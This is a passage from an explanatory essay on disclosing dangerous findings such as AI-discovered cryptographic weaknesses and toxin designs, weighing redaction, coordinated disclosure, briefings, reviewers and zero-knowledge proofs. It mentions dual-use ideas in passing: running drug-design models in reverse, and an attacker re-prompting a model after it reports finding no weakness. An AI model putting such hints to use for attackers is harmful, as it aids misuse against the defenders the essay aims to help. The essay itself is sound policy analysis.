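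The team made none of the molecules and did not publish the list. They also didn't check how easily anyone could make them, which is usually harder than thinking of them. Many of the predictions may have been wrong. Far more capable models now exist, so the experiment is mainly of historical interest, but it shows a limit of redaction. The team could keep the molecules secret, but they could not give the warning without revealing the idea of using a drug-design model in reverse, which takes only one sentence to explain.

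Telling only the governments and companies able to restrict such tools would not have reached the many other chemists who were using similar software without having thought about the danger. Publishing was probably reasonable, because the idea was simple enough for others to have had it already and making a weapon would still be hard.

### Ways to hold back the method

Redaction works best when the evidence for a danger does not depend on the removed details. Judith's single page is a good candidate, since a forged signature proves that forgery is possible however the model produced it. Redaction fails when defenders need the missing details, as the bird flu laboratories did, or when a competent reader can easily work them out.

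In responsible disclosure, also called coordinated disclosure, researchers withhold the details only until an agreed date. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, normally allows 90 days. Without a deadline, a company may leave the flaw unrepaired. Anthropic used a short version of this approach with HAWK, whose designers had a month or two to study the attack. The approach suits flaws that one company can repair. Even then, attackers can find the flaw by comparing the old software with the repaired version, then attack anyone who hasn't updated.

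A confidential briefing lets defenders start work before the public knows anything. Cloudflare received one before Prince's post, and Judith could brief the security teams of the largest phone makers if the approved channels failed. But the secret becomes harder to keep with each new recipient. If 50 organisations each have an independent 2% chance of leaking it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. With five organisations, the chance falls to about 10%, but thousands of smaller firms would hear nothing.

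A trusted reviewer can look at the full method and tell everyone else whether the warning is true. The NSA briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, whose technical chief, Ollie Whitehouse, then said publicly, "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). His statement is useful evidence, but the centre is part of GCHQ, a codebreaking agency, so people who distrust the NSA may not consider the centre very independent.

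Christopher Soghoian, the cybersecurity researcher who criticised the NSA's restrictions, argues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) that academic cryptographers should receive briefings and be free to talk about them. He understands that those who know the details have sworn secrecy and could lose access to further information if they spoke. He would also like the standards agency NIST, rather than the NSA, to speak for the government. NIST (2026) said it had assessed Anthropic's research and remained confident in the newer standards, but Soghoian thinks this referred to Anthropic's published papers on lattices, not the secret findings.

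Reviewers can also disagree, as they did in the 12 to 6 vote on Fouchier's paper, and the public cannot judge who is right without seeing what the reviewers saw. Reviewers are most convincing when they come from several institutions with different interests and are free to disagree publicly.

### Proof without the method

Cryptographers have another way to make a claim believable. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why it is true. In March 2026 Google researchers used one to support an estimate that a future quantum computer could break 256-bit elliptic curves with fewer than 500,000 qubits, the basic units of such a machine. That was roughly a twentieth of earlier estimates. They kept the central part of the attack, a quantum circuit, secret. In simplified form, the proof worked like this:

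1. Google published a fingerprint of the circuit, a short string of characters that would not match any other circuit.
2. A public program ran the secret circuit on thousands of test problems and counted the operations it needed. The fingerprint determined the problems, so Google could not choose easy ones.
3. Google published a short mathematical proof that the program had run correctly and that the circuit had passed. Anyone could check the proof without seeing the circuit.

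The proof showed that Google had a circuit of a certain size that gave correct answers on the tests. It did not cover the whole headline estimate, because the number of qubits also depended on assumptions about how reliable future machines will be. Experts had to judge those assumptions in the usual way.

The program that does the checking also has to be sound. In April the security firm Trail of Bits exploited bugs in Google's program to produce a valid-looking proof that it had a better circuit, when it did not. Google fixed the program, and the bugs did not show that its estimate was wrong, but they meant that a proof accepted by the first version could have been forged.

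OpenAI and Anthropic offered no such proof in their December statement. Solving a public challenge problem that nobody else could solve would prove their claim without any special mathematics, but their attack may take too much computing power to run in full. If they used a proof system instead, they would have to choose it with care, because some of the most compact ones use pairing-based cryptography, which is on the NSA's list of things to look for.

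Judith would need a zero-knowledge proof only if a signature forged on an expert's test key revealed how the model made it. She could then prove that she had a signature that passes the usual public check, without showing the signature. The expert would have to be someone nobody suspected of giving her the private key.

This only works for claims that a computer can check. No program can confirm that a virus spreads between ferrets, that a model will escape human control next year, or that a manager ignored a warning. People who make those claims have to rely on documents and reviewers.

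### When the main clue is that it can be done

None of these techniques helps much when the most valuable information about an attack is that it exists. A zero-knowledge proof can even make matters worse, because it convinces attackers as well as defenders that the attack exists.

Suppose searching for an attack costs a criminal group $1 million and a working attack would be worth $20 million. The search is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 5%. If the group thinks the chance is 1%, it expects to lose $800,000 and won't search. If a convincing warning raises its estimate to 20%, it expects to gain $3 million. A group that put the chance at 30% before the warning would already be searching, so the warning would change little. Warnings therefore help attackers most when nearly everyone had thought the attack impossible, which is also when defenders are least prepared.

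Anthropic's work on AES suggests that the same can be true of AI models. In its first runs, Claude repeatedly concluded that there was nothing to find because so many experts had studied the cipher. It found the improved attack only after a researcher had urged it several times to look for new ideas. An attacker who knows that a weakness exists has a good reason to keep prompting a model after it reports finding nothing. Anthropic and OpenAI also told rivals what kind of tool to use when they announced that unreleased models had found the December weaknesses.

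Judith can leave some clues out of her page. Device makers have to know which type of signature is weak and that a criminal group could afford to forge it. They don't need to know that an AI model did it in two days, or that it cost $40,000 rather than $400,000. A vaguer page would be a little less persuasive, but she could make up for that by forging a signature for an expert's test key. She should also assume that attackers will guess the target once the first phone maker visibly starts replacing its signatures.

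Her managers are therefore partly right that a hint would prompt attackers to look for the method. But the attackers would still have to find it, and as far as she knows, nobody outside her company has it. A release with a failed filter would spare them that search.
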